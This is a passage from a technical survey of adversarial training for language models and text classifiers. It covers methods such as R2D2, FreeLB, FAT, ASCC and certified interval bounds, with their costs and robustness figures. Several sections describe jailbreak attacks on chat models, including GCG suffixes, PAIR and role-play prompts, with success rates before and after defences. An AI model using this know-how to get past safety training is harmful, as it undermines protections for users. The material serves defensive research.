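| Best-first search, refreshed at every step | 78.9% | 271 |

Eight random versions gave more robustness than either set of static examples, in about a seventh of the time. The random versions probably cover more of the possible changes, while a static example exploits a weakness that the retrained model may no longer have. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, 12 random versions reached 63.0% and static examples from the best-first search reached 62.3%. Training took 13 times as long as ordinary training with the random versions and 63 times as long with the static examples. On short film reviews, random sampling did slightly worse than the best-first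 search, at 84.2% against 84.6%. The average review had only about 28 permitted versions, which limited how much the methods' results could differ.

The results with refreshed examples help explain why static examples did so little in Jin and colleagues' experiment. With TextFooler on IMDB, refreshing raised robust accuracy from 49.0% to 67.4% and hardly changed the training time. Refreshing also gives the model more distinct examples, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of outdated examples from that of too few examples. The best result still required the most computation, 271 times the ordinary training time.

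These figures are not directly comparable with A2T's. Ivgi and Berant used stricter rules after finding that TextFooler sometimes reversed the meaning of a review, for example by replacing "compelling" with "unconvincing". They also limited the attacker to changing about 10% of the words. Under looser rules, random sampling would have to cover many more combinations and might work less well.

### A pool of prompts for chat models

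For chat models, the simplest way to refresh attacks less often is to store a set of them and reuse it, as Chen and colleagues do in SecPO. R2D2, by Mazeika and colleagues, stores its prompts but keeps improving them. It adapts an idea from image models, where researchers carry adversarial changes over from one weight update to the next. Each update changes the model only slightly, so a prompt that nearly worked before the update is a better starting point than a random string.

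R2D2 begins with a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with a harmful answer that the attack tries to make more likely. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Improve each with five steps of GCG, the token search described earlier, against the current model.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
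4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

Over the 500 updates in the published experiment, R2D2 draws a prompt about 22 times (500 × 8/180) if it is never reset, and gives it about 111 steps, compared with 500 in a full GCG search. The model changes over the course of those steps, with an average of 22 updates between draws. R2D2 therefore trains on prompts that are partly out of date and less refined than those from a full search.

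At 20 minutes per search, full searches for eight prompts before each of the 500 updates would take about 1,300 hours on one A100 processor. The R2D2 run, including the weight updates, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. With the 32 prompts per update that Xhonneux and colleagues counted in the published code, full searches would take more than 5,000 processor-hours.

Training on partial searches still provided substantial protection against full ones. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size with conventional safety training. The two models also differ in ways unrelated to R2D2, so this comparison does not isolate the method's effect. On a benchmark of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, while a conventionally trained model built on the same base scored 6.5.

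### Training on shorter suffixes

GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a request. Longer suffixes give the attacker more options, but Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the suffix length needed in training grows only with the square root of the length used in the attack.

Their proof concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with a single linear attention layer. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a regression problem, each with d input values, and the model predicts the answer for a new input. The attacker adds M more examples and may shift the inputs of each by a limited distance. If training uses M_train shifted examples and the later attack uses M_test, the model's expected error under attack is at most

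O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the two lengths, and it grows with the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If the attack becomes four times as long, M_test² grows by a factor of 16. Doubling the training length makes M_train⁴ grow by the same factor, so the bound stays the same.

The theorem describes how the required length grows, but not how many tokens a real chat model needs. It gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error could depend on length differently. The proof assumes that the added examples do not greatly outnumber the original ones. It applies to training on an upper bound of the loss, because the exact inner maximum is too hard to solve.

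Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of a fixed length (M_train), from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens (M_test). For all five models, GCG's success rate correlated strongly with √M_test / M_train, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the general pattern but does not establish the square root specifically, because other ratios that rise with the attack length and fall with the training length could also correlate well.

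The benefit is clearer in their results for Vicuna-13B, a larger chat model. Without adversarial training, GCG succeeded on 92% to 99% of requests, depending on the suffix length. After training on 5-token suffixes, its success rate was 11% with 5-token suffixes but 68% with 120-token ones. After training on 20-token suffixes, its success rate stayed between 6% and 12% at every length, including 7% at 120 tokens, six times the training length.

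The attacker had 500 steps regardless of suffix length. GCG changes one token per step, so each position in a 120-token suffix changed about four times on average. A longer search might have succeeded more often, although 500 steps were enough to break the undefended model on 98% of requests at that length.

Shorter suffixes save time because each pass processes fewer tokens. Cutting suffixes from 50 tokens to 20 reduced Vicuna-7B's training time by about a third, from 20.4 hours to 13.8. Shortening the search saved more. Fu and colleagues used 150 steps with 64 candidate strings each, or roughly 9,750 forward passes per prompt, compared with 256,500 for a standard search on one model. This let them run a new search for each of the eight adversarial prompts in every update, without keeping a pool. The 13.8-hour run still covered only 125 updates and 1,000 adversarial prompts.

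Protection against longer suffixes did not always extend to other kinds of prompts. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of a fixed role-play prompt from 76% to zero. But PAIR, which uses readable prompts, still succeeded on 42% of requests, down from 84%. Training on longer suffixes did not help, and PAIR succeeded on 55% of requests after training on 50-token suffixes.

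## Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Embedding-level adversarial training does not have to turn a perturbation back into text, so it can follow the gradient freely. Its methods differ in how many steps they take, how they use the gradients, and where they allow an embedding to move.

### One step along the gradient

Miyato and colleagues take a single step. They join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long list, s. An average IMDB review in their data has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so s has 61,184 entries. The perturbation is

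r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ log p(y | s)

Here p(y | s) is the probability the classifier gives the correct label y, g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s, and ‖g‖ is the length of g (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Dividing by ‖g‖ and multiplying by ε gives the perturbation length ε. If the loss were linear near s, no other perturbation of that length would raise it more.

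Training adds the loss at s + r to the ordinary loss. The forward and backward passes for the ordinary loss can also be used to compute g, so the method needs only one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass per text. For 20,000 reviews, that is 40,000 extra passes per epoch, compared with about 22.7 million for TextFooler.

Adding random noise would be even simpler, but it is a much weaker test of the model. With 61,184 entries, a random shift is almost at right angles to the gradient. The part that points along the gradient is typically about 0.4% of the shift's length (1/√61,184), so the loss barely changes.

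The model could also make the perturbation harmless by learning embeddings with larger values, since a shift of length ε would then matter less. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalizing the embeddings so that each of the 256 entries has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the words in the training texts.

Their virtual variant does not need labels. It looks for the perturbation that changes the classifier's output most, whether or not the output was correct, and adds this term to the loss:

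KL[ p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. It is therefore at its minimum when r is zero, so its gradient there is also zero. To get a usable direction, the method adds a tiny random shift and computes the gradient at that point. This takes three forward passes and two backward passes, plus another backward pass if the text has a label and also contributes to the ordinary loss. The method allows the classifier to train on unlabelled text, such as the 50,000 unlabelled reviews that accompany the 25,000 labelled ones in IMDB.

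### Several steps for the price of their gradients

One step may miss a worse perturbation elsewhere within the radius. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, therefore adapt projected gradient descent, the standard method for images, and take K steps of the form

δ ← Π [ δ + α · g / ‖g‖ ]

Dividing the gradient g by its length gives every step length α. If the perturbation δ is then longer than ε, Π shortens it to length ε.

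The standard method uses the K backward passes only to find δ, but each of them can also compute the gradient with respect to the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch", saves those gradients instead of discarding them:

1. Start from a small random perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradients for both the weights and the embeddings.
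3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total and move the perturbation one step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K rounds, then update the weights once with the total.

With K = 3, this takes three forward and three backward passes per update, compared with four of each for the standard method and one of each for ordinary training. The update resembles one from a batch three times as large, in which every text appears with three different perturbations.

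The saving also weakens the average perturbation, because the first of the K points is only random noise and the algorithm never runs the model at the last point it reaches. Zhu and colleagues argue that varying the size of the perturbations is useful, because the model learns to give stable outputs at several sizes. They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security.

FreeLB keeps the weights fixed until all K steps are complete. FreeAT, an earlier method for images, updates them after every step, so each new perturbation is based on a gradient computed before the latest update. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, would cause a similar problem if the selection changed at each step, because each gradient would come from a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore switch off the same parts for all K steps.

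They also checked whether gradient steps reliably find the worst perturbation. Within a radius equal to 1% of the length of a text's embeddings, searches from 100 random starting points ended at almost the same loss. Finding the worst perturbation is therefore tractable for embeddings, as it is for images, at least within a small radius.

### Penalising changes in the output

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add a penalty for any change in the model's output within a small neighbourhood of each text. Training minimises

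L(θ) + λ · average of max [ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) + KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)) ]

where L is the ordinary loss, f gives the output probabilities, x is the text's embeddings, and x̃ ranges over all points at which no entry differs from x by more than ε. The weight λ, which was 1, 3 or 5 in their experiments, sets the importance of the penalty. Like Miyato and colleagues' virtual variant, the penalty ignores the label, but it adds the divergence in both directions.

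The penalty is low for small changes and grows quickly for large ones. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "positive" from 88% to 86%, the expression in square brackets is about 0.0035. If it lowers the probability to 43%, which reverses the label, the expression is about 1.02, roughly 290 times as large.

Jiang and colleagues set the radius ε to 0.00001 and take one gradient step. The step size is 0.001, a hundred times the radius, so the projection cuts the larger entries back to the edge of the neighbourhood. This neighbourhood is far too small to contain another word. The penalty makes the output smoother around the training texts, but it would protect against a real synonym only if that smoothness extended much farther.

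SMART has a second penalty for moving too far from a running average of the model's earlier versions, which is meant to stop a large model from overfitting a small dataset. By a count of the operations in the algorithm, an update with both penalties takes four forward and three backward passes. The running average also requires a second copy of the weights in memory.

### Starting from the previous epoch's perturbation

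Classifiers tend to reach their final accuracy on ordinary text after a few epochs, while robustness keeps improving for longer. Slow inner loops may therefore limit robustness by limiting the number of epochs. Yang, Liu and He addressed this in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) by returning to a single step. Their revised account of the method, FAT, is *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025). It reports that training BERT on IMDB with a ten-step search took about two hours per epoch on one GPU.

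Two observations support the method. Yang and colleagues generated perturbations for 1,000 IMDB reviews with one step and with several, and compared the sign of each entry, which shows whether the number went up or down. The signs matched in more than 90% of the entries. Between successive epochs of FAT training, the signs for the same review matched in 77% to 97% of the entries. Random signs would match in about 50%.

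Agreement between signs is a rough measure of similarity because it ignores the size of each change. The cosine between two perturbations is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If all entries had the same size, 90% agreement would mean a cosine of 0.8, and 77% agreement a cosine of 0.54. The true cosine could be higher if the signs differ mainly in small entries. It would probably be lower for a larger radius, because the gradient can change more between steps.

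FAT uses the second observation to choose its starting point:

δ₀ = u ⊙ sign(δ′) / √(n·d)

δ = δ₀ + ε · g / ‖g‖

Here δ′ is the same text's perturbation from the previous epoch, and u is a list of random numbers between 0 and ε₀. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, n is the number of words, d is the number of entries per word, and g is the gradient of the loss at δ₀. Yang and colleagues set ε₀ to 0.05 and ε to 0.2, which makes the starting shift only about 0.03 long, compared with 0.2 for the gradient step. The old perturbation therefore contributes little to the new one directly, and mostly determines where the model computes the gradient.

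Each FAT update takes two forward and two backward passes, one pair to find the perturbation and one to train on it. For N texts, E epochs and T search steps, multi-step training takes N·E·(T + 1) backward passes, while FAT takes 2·N·E. With 25,000 reviews and five search steps, ten epochs of multi-step training take 1.5 million backward passes, the same number as 30 epochs of FAT.

FAT-I, a variant in the 2024 paper, saves more time by computing new perturbations only once every I epochs and reusing them in between. Training takes (I + 1)/(2I) times as long as with FAT, or 75% as long for I = 2 and 67% for I = 3. The reused perturbations may be out of date, like adversarial texts that are refreshed less often.

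Both versions have to store data for every training text. BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so 25,000 reviews averaging 268 words have about 5 billion entries. FAT stores only the signs, which would take about 0.6 GB. FAT-I stores the full values, which would take about 20 GB at standard precision.

### Why a ball around a word can miss its synonyms

All the points within distance ε of an embedding form a ball, and apart from SMART, the methods above search within a ball or something close to it. An example with two numbers per word shows how poorly this shape can match the choices of someone who replaces words. Suppose a classifier computes the score

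3 × (first number) + 4 × (second number)

and labels a word positive if the score is above zero. The word "gripping" has the embedding (1, 0), so its score is 3.

The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights (3, 4). These have length 5, so with ε = 0.5 the worst shift is

−0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (−0.3, −0.4)

It moves the embedding to (0.7, −0.4), where the score is 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5. The classifier is still correct at the worst point in the ball, so it is robust by the standard of embedding-level training. The table adds two synonyms of "gripping" and one word with the opposite sentiment.

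| Word | Embedding | Score | Distance from "gripping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| riveting | (0.8, −0.5) | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| absorbing | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| tedious | (0.4, −0.5) | −0.8 | 0.78 |

The classifier passed the test on the ball of radius 0.5 around "gripping", but replacing "gripping" with "absorbing" still changes the predicted label. "Absorbing" is 0.92 away, so it lies outside the ball, which contains no word except "gripping" itself. Training on the ball therefore uses points that no attacker can produce with text and leaves out a replacement that works.

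A larger ball would include "absorbing", but with a radius of 0.92 it would also include "tedious". Training would then push the classifier to label "tedious" positive whenever it used that point as a perturbed version of "gripping". Words with opposite meanings can also be close together in real embeddings. In Miyato and colleagues' classifier without adversarial training, "bad" was among the nearest neighbours of "good", since both adjectives describe the same nouns.

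However, training on a ball can also protect against a synonym outside it. Only the part of the shift from "gripping" to "absorbing" that lies along the worst direction lowers the score, and its length is (3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.7. Suppose training with a radius of 0.7 adds a constant of 0.6 to every score. The worst point in the ball around "gripping" then scores 3.6 − 3.5 = 0.1, and "absorbing" also scores 0.1, while "tedious" stays negative at −0.2. The classifier now labels "absorbing" and "tedious" correctly, although neither is inside the ball. Whether embedding-level training protects against synonyms in this way depends on the arrangement of the words and the choice of radius.

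The distances between word embeddings in real models are large compared with the usual perturbation radius. Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5 worked well on IMDB. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over 239 words, moves each word by about 0.32, which is only about 2% of the typical length of their rescaled embeddings (about 16, the square root of 256). The whole perturbation could instead be applied to one word, but a text attack often replaces several words and moves each one to another embedding.

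An adversary that perturbs embeddings within a small ball can make changes that no text can produce, but it may not reach every permitted word replacement, so neither it nor an adversary limited to changing text is stronger in every case. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding-level adversary as strictly stronger because of the extra changes it can make, which would be true if the radius were large enough to reach every permitted replacement. Raina and colleagues note that researchers have attributed the limited success of embedding-level training to perturbations that do not resemble real attacks on text. Later methods try to make the perturbation region match the words better.

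### Giving important words a larger budget

A single limit for the whole text treats all its words alike, even though some hardly affect the label. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, divide the budget unequally. Their method extends FreeLB and gives each token i its own perturbation, ηᵢ, with the update

ηᵢ ← nᵢ · (ηᵢ + α · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖), where nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / max ‖ηⱼ‖

Here gᵢ is the gradient for that token, and the maximum is over all tokens in the text. The factor nᵢ is 1 for the token that has moved farthest and smaller for the others. If "gripping" has moved by 0.4 and "hour" by 0.1, their factors are 1 and 0.25. If the next step would bring both shifts to a length of 0.5, the scaling leaves the shift of "gripping" at 0.5 and shortens that of "hour" to 0.125. The method then limits the total length to ε as before.

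TAVAT takes its starting perturbations from a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. After K steps, it saves each token's final shift in the table and uses it the next time the token appears in any text. A shift learned for "gripping" in one review can therefore carry over to another. FAT also reuses old perturbations, but it stores them separately for each training text.

TAVAT still adds FreeLB's perturbation of the whole text, but one backward pass gives the gradients for both perturbations, so it needs the same number of passes as FreeLB. The main extra requirement is memory for the table, which is as large as the model's embedding table. A larger budget can bring an important word closer to its synonyms. But the gradient still determines the direction, and nothing steers the perturbation towards a real word.

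### Mixing a word with its synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replace the ball with a region built from a list of synonyms. Their method, ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), represents a perturbed word as a mixture:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T

The vectors v₁ to v_T are the embeddings of the original word and its synonyms. The weights w₁ to w_T are never negative and add up to 1. All the weighted averages they can produce form the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the smallest region that contains every embedding and the straight line segment between any two of its points. For "gripping", "riveting" and "absorbing", the hull is a triangle with the three words at its corners, and "tedious" lies outside it.

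The search changes the weights, and the embedding follows. ASCC starts with unrestricted numbers ŵ₁ to ŵ_T and converts them with the softmax function:

wⱼ = exp(ŵⱼ) / [exp(ŵ₁) + … + exp(ŵ_T)]

Whatever values the search produces, the resulting weights are positive and add up to 1, so the point always stays in the hull. This avoids a projection step, which would require recomputing the hull's corners every time training changed the embeddings.

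For the simple classifier in the example, the worst point in the hull is always a real word, because a straight-line function reaches its lowest value at a corner. A neural network can have its worst point in the middle, at a mixture that corresponds to no word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty based on the entropy of the weights:

H(w) = −(w₁ log w₁ + … + w_T log w_T)

The entropy is 0.69 for an equal mixture of two words and 0.06 for a mixture of 99% and 1%, so the penalty favours points close to a single word. When Dong and colleagues plotted 300 perturbations of the word "actually", those generated with the penalty were close to real substitutes. If the penalty is too strong, the search mostly moves towards a word and fails to find perturbations that do much harm.

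Mixing also changes which embeddings training updates. In a ball, the perturbation is a separate quantity added to one word's embedding, so training on it does not update the synonyms' embeddings. In ASCC, every synonym with a positive weight receives part of the update. Training can therefore move the embedding of "absorbing" to the correct side of the boundary.

The search takes ten steps per update. Including the passes for the original text and the final perturbation, each update takes about 12 forward and 12 backward passes, 12 times as many as ordinary training. On an older GPU, Dong and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to train small networks on IMDB and 12 to 15 hours on a much larger set of sentence pairs.

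*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also uses the convex hull, but begins with random mixtures. Its method, DNE, draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 1. One setting controls how concentrated the weights are, ranging from a single word per draw to the average of all the synonyms. DNE then takes gradient steps within the hull to find mixtures that increase the model's loss, and trains on the point reached at every step.

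DNE also randomises the model's predictions. For each text, the classifier draws several random mixtures, processes them all and combines the results, giving more weight to confident ones. If an attacker has replaced "gripping" with "absorbing", these mixtures contain synonyms of "absorbing", some of which may not be synonyms of "gripping". During training, DNE therefore uses a larger hull that includes the synonyms of each synonym. With up to eight synonyms per word, this hull could include as many as 73 words (1 + 8 + 64). Meaning can drift over two steps, so DNE gives the more distant words less than half the expected weight of the direct synonyms.

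Unlike the others, this defence requires extra computation after training. With k mixtures per text, every prediction takes k forward passes. The randomness could also make robustness harder to measure, because it adds noise to the confidence scores that guide attacks such as TextFooler.

Both methods treat every point in the hull as having the same meaning as the original word. Zhou and colleagues state this as an assumption, and human readers can't check it for a point that is not a word. It is more plausible for the hull than for a large ball, since the hull's corners are all synonyms.

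### Certifying a box around the synonyms

A gradient search can miss the worst perturbation, so training on the perturbations it finds doesn't guarantee robustness. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the search with a calculation that covers every combination of synonyms at once. The paper adapts interval bound propagation, a technique from image recognition that computes the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take.

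The calculation starts by drawing a box around each word's synonyms. For each entry of the embedding, it takes the smallest and the largest value found among them. In the example, the first entry ranges from 0.1 to 1 and the second from −0.5 to 0. The classifier's score must then be between

3 × 0.1 + 4 × (−0.5) = −1.7 and 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3

In a deeper network, each layer computes new ranges from those of the layer before, up to the loss. If the label is correct even at the worst end of the final range, no combination of synonyms from the list can change it. This proof covers a median of 10³¹ altered versions per IMDB review without testing any of them.

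The bounds are safe but often too wide. The lowest actual score among the three synonyms is −0.5, but the lower bound is −1.7 because the box has a corner at (0.1, −0.5), where there is no word. With the added constant of 0.6, the classifier labels all three words correctly, but the lower bound is −1.1, so the method cannot certify the text. Failure to certify a text therefore does not show that an attack exists. The box also contains "tedious", which the triangle excluded.

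This problem is worse with more dimensions. Jia and colleagues used word vectors with 300 dimensions, and in that space a box that is 10% too wide in each direction has about 2.6 trillion times the volume it should. Later layers add errors because the calculation treats their inputs as independent. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always zero. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no certified result for interval bounds on BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

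Jia and colleagues reduce the looseness by including the bounds in training. The loss combines the ordinary loss with its upper bound:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound

Minimising the second term trains the network's weights to keep the ranges narrow. An extra layer rearranges the word vectors so that a box fits each group of synonyms more closely. Starting with full-size boxes makes the loss harder to minimise, so training begins with boxes of zero size and gradually expands them while κ rises from zero. In parallel work, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a simplex, a region whose corners are the permitted substitutions, and then propagates intervals. It covers changes to characters as well as words.

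Interval training has no inner loop. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network alongside the ordinary value, which takes about as much computation as two extra forward and two extra backward passes.

### The price of each method and the problem of the synonym list

The table lists the number of passes for one update on a labelled text. The counts follow from the published algorithms, and actual running times will differ.

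| Method | Permitted region | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 1 | 1 | None |
| Miyato and colleagues, with labels | Ball | 2 | 2 | None |
| Miyato and colleagues, virtual variant | Ball | 3 | 3 | None |
| FreeLB, three steps | Ball | 3 | 3 | None |
| SMART | Very small box | 4 | 3 | Second copy of the weights |
| FAT | Approximately a ball | 2 | 2 | Stored signs for every training text |
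| TAVAT, three steps | Ball with token budgets | 3 | 3 | Table of perturbations for the vocabulary |
| ASCC, ten steps | Hull of synonyms | 12 | 12 | Synonym list |
| DNE, T steps | Hull of synonyms and their synonyms | At least T + 1 | At least T + 1 | Synonym list, several passes per prediction |
| Interval bounds | Box around synonyms | About 3 | About 3 | Synonym list |

The more important difference between these methods may be that ASCC, DNE and interval bounds require a list of synonyms before training starts.

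Yang and colleagues object that defenders do not know which replacements an attacker will use. Some attacks take synonyms from a table of embeddings, others use a thesaurus, and others use a language model to find words that fit the sentence, so their lists differ. The experiments with ASCC, DNE and Jia and colleagues' interval bounds avoided much of this difficulty because all three drew their synonyms from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A certificate for that list does not cover words missing from it. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier experiments found that such defences can lose much of their effect when the attacker's list differs from the defender's.

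A defender could use a longer list, but it would have the same problem as a large ball. Synonyms of synonyms soon include words with different meanings, and Dong and colleagues point out that treating every linked word as equivalent makes it harder for the classifier to tell texts apart. The objection also does not show that a ball is better. FAT needs no list because it does not try to identify real replacements, so its radius may be too small to reach some synonyms but large enough to reach words with the opposite meaning. An incomplete list can also help with words outside it, if their embeddings lie in similar directions to those of the listed words.

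Which approach works better against an unfamiliar attack therefore has to be tested experimentally. For chat models, however, no synonym list can cover the attacker's options, so embedding-level training has to rely on a general limit such as a ball.

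## How much robustness text classifiers keep

The share of robustness that BERT-type classifiers keep ranges from below zero to above 100%, and it varies with the attack even within one study. Results also differ between studies that use larger perturbations or train for longer.

### Both kinds of training on film reviews

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares eight ways of training BERT on short film reviews and on IMDB, using four word-substitution attacks on each classifier. Three of the methods generate adversarial text during training: A2T, BERT-Attack and a variant of A2T. BERT-Attack and the A2T variant both take their replacements from a language model. Two other methods perturb the embeddings with three gradient steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) training trains on the worst perturbation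 it finds, while LDS penalises changes in the model's output, much as SMART does. Two more add altered text without searching for adversarial examples, and the last is ordinary training.

The table compares PGD training with BERT-Attack training, which reduced the attack success rate in all eight tests. The BAE attack masks words and uses a language model to fill the gaps.

| Data and attack | Ordinary training | Text-level (BERT-Attack) | Embedding-level (PGD) | Retained share |
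|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, TextFooler | 82.1% | 79.3% | 87.8% | −204% |
| Short reviews, A2T | 33.8% | 26.5% | 20.9% | 177% |
| Short reviews, BAE | 52.1% | 44.0% | 52.9% | −10% |
| Short reviews, particle swarm | 79.8% | 74.7% | 80.7% | −18% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 80.6% | 72.8% | 94.7% | −181% |
| IMDB, A2T | 59.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% | 163% |
| IMDB, BAE | 68.8% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 72% |
| IMDB, particle swarm | 46.4% | 30.2% | 66.2% | −122% |

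A negative share, which occurred in five of the eight tests, means the attack succeeded more often after embedding-level training than after ordinary training. PGD training beat text-level training only against A2T's attack, which ranks words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings. Training on embedding perturbations tends to shrink that gradient, so the attack may have selected worse words to replace.

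Averaged over the four attacks, PGD training's retained share was 25% on the short reviews and −21% on IMDB. The shares were similar, at 31% and −16%, with the A2T variant as the text-level method. LDS did worse than PGD training, with shares of 8% and −68% relative to BERT-Attack training.

The perturbations in this study were very small, which may explain much of the poor result. Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbation length to 0.003, whereas FAT uses 0.2. They describe their two embedding-level methods as basic versions and their results as lower bounds on what improved versions would achieve.

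The text-level results were also uneven. A2T training raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% to 86.5%, although Yoo and Qi had found that it reduced the rate. The best defence on IMDB was back-translation, which adds reviews translated into another language and back, and requires no adversarial search. It reduced the average success rate to 41.6%, compared with 49.2% for the best of the three adversarial methods. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that long reviews yield more varied translations. On the short reviews, back-translation did about as well as the best adversarial methods, with a success rate of 56.5% compared with 56.1%.

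Embedding-level training with PGD took far less time than the three text-level methods. On IMDB, PGD training took 158 minutes, twice as long as ordinary training, while the text-level methods took 19 to 20 times as long as ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training on the short reviews, PGD training took 1.8 times as long and the text-level methods took 12 to 13 times as long.

PGD training also gave the best accuracy on unaltered text. On the short reviews, it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.6%, while the text-level methods reduced it to between 83.6% and 84.6%. The gap was wider for the same classifiers on Yelp reviews, which were not in their training data. PGD training raised accuracy there from 87.1% to 88.2%, while the text-level methods lowered it to between 80.4% and 83.6%. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the losses to substitutions that change a review's meaning, which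 a very small shift in the embeddings is unlikely to do.

### Accuracy gains and robustness

The best-known results for embedding-level training are also about accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks. FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a bigger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. The 88.8 comes from an ensemble of seven models per task. BERT's score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on a small set of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, but fell slightly on a test of paraphrases.

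Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in the embedding space. They used 2,000 gradient steps to search a small ball around each text for the largest rise in the loss. For RoBERTa-large on a test of grammatical judgement, the median rise was 0.00014 after FreeLB, 0.00061 after ordinary training and 0.0128 after PGD training. FreeLB therefore made the model more stable near the original embeddings, but the researchers did not test attacks that replace words.

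Raina and colleagues later ran such attacks on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training it with FreeLB on short film reviews. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 19.5%, a gain little larger than the variation between training runs. Better scores on ordinary text are therefore poor evidence that a classifier can resist word substitutions.

### Larger perturbations

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences on news articles and IMDB reviews under the same rules. The defences had no access to the attacker's synonyms. The attacker could replace at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in an IMDB review, and could make at most 50 queries per word of text.

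For BERT on the news articles, the table compares PGD training with a defence that adds adversarial texts to the training data. The TextBugger attack changes both characters and words.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial texts added | PGD training | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 79.6% | 58.9% | 73.9% | 28% |
| TextBugger | 75.0% | 53.9% | 71.9% | 15% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.0% | 54.5% | 58.5% | 76% |

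As in Altinisik and colleagues' ranking, text-level training gave more robustness than standard PGD training. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.4% with the added texts and 94.7% with PGD training.

The best defence in the benchmark was FreeLB++, an embedding-level method. Li and colleagues noticed that the original FreeLB keeps its perturbations within a fairly small radius, so they let FreeLB++ take more steps and search a larger region. On the news articles, FreeLB++ was 13.6 percentage points more accurate under TextFooler attacks than RanMASK, the strongest earlier defence, which combines predictions on randomly masked copies of a text. It also raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Li and colleagues report that FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy on both clean and adversarial text, which implies that it keeps more than 100% of the robustness gained by adding adversarial texts to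 the training data.

That comparison probably favours the embedding-level method. Adding adversarial texts to a dataset usually means generating them once, and Ivgi and Berant found that refreshed examples gave much more robustness than static ones. FreeLB++ beat a less compute-intensive form of text-level training, and the share of robustness it retains could be lower when measured against training on refreshed examples. The results also depend on the limits on replacements and queries, which Li and colleagues imposed because almost no model stays accurate against an attacker with a very large number of queries.

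### Longer training

FAT, the single-step method by Yang and colleagues, gives some of the largest reported gains in robustness. The table shows BERT's accuracy under three attacks after ordinary training and after FAT. QNLI consists of question and sentence pairs, and DBpedia contains short encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

| Data | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
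| IMDB reviews | 24.5% → 70.8% | 20.3% → 55.1% | 48.7% → 75.0% | 95.0% → 95.0% |
| News articles | 20.5% → 62.3% | 6.5% → 48.0% | 42.7% → 63.6% | 94.9% → 95.1% |
| QNLI | 5.3% → 48.3% | 3.5% → 33.0% | 10.9% → 44.3% | 90.6% → 91.1% |
| DBpedia | 19.0% → 92.0% | 28.4% → 81.3% | 53.3% → 92.9% | 99.3% → 99.4% |

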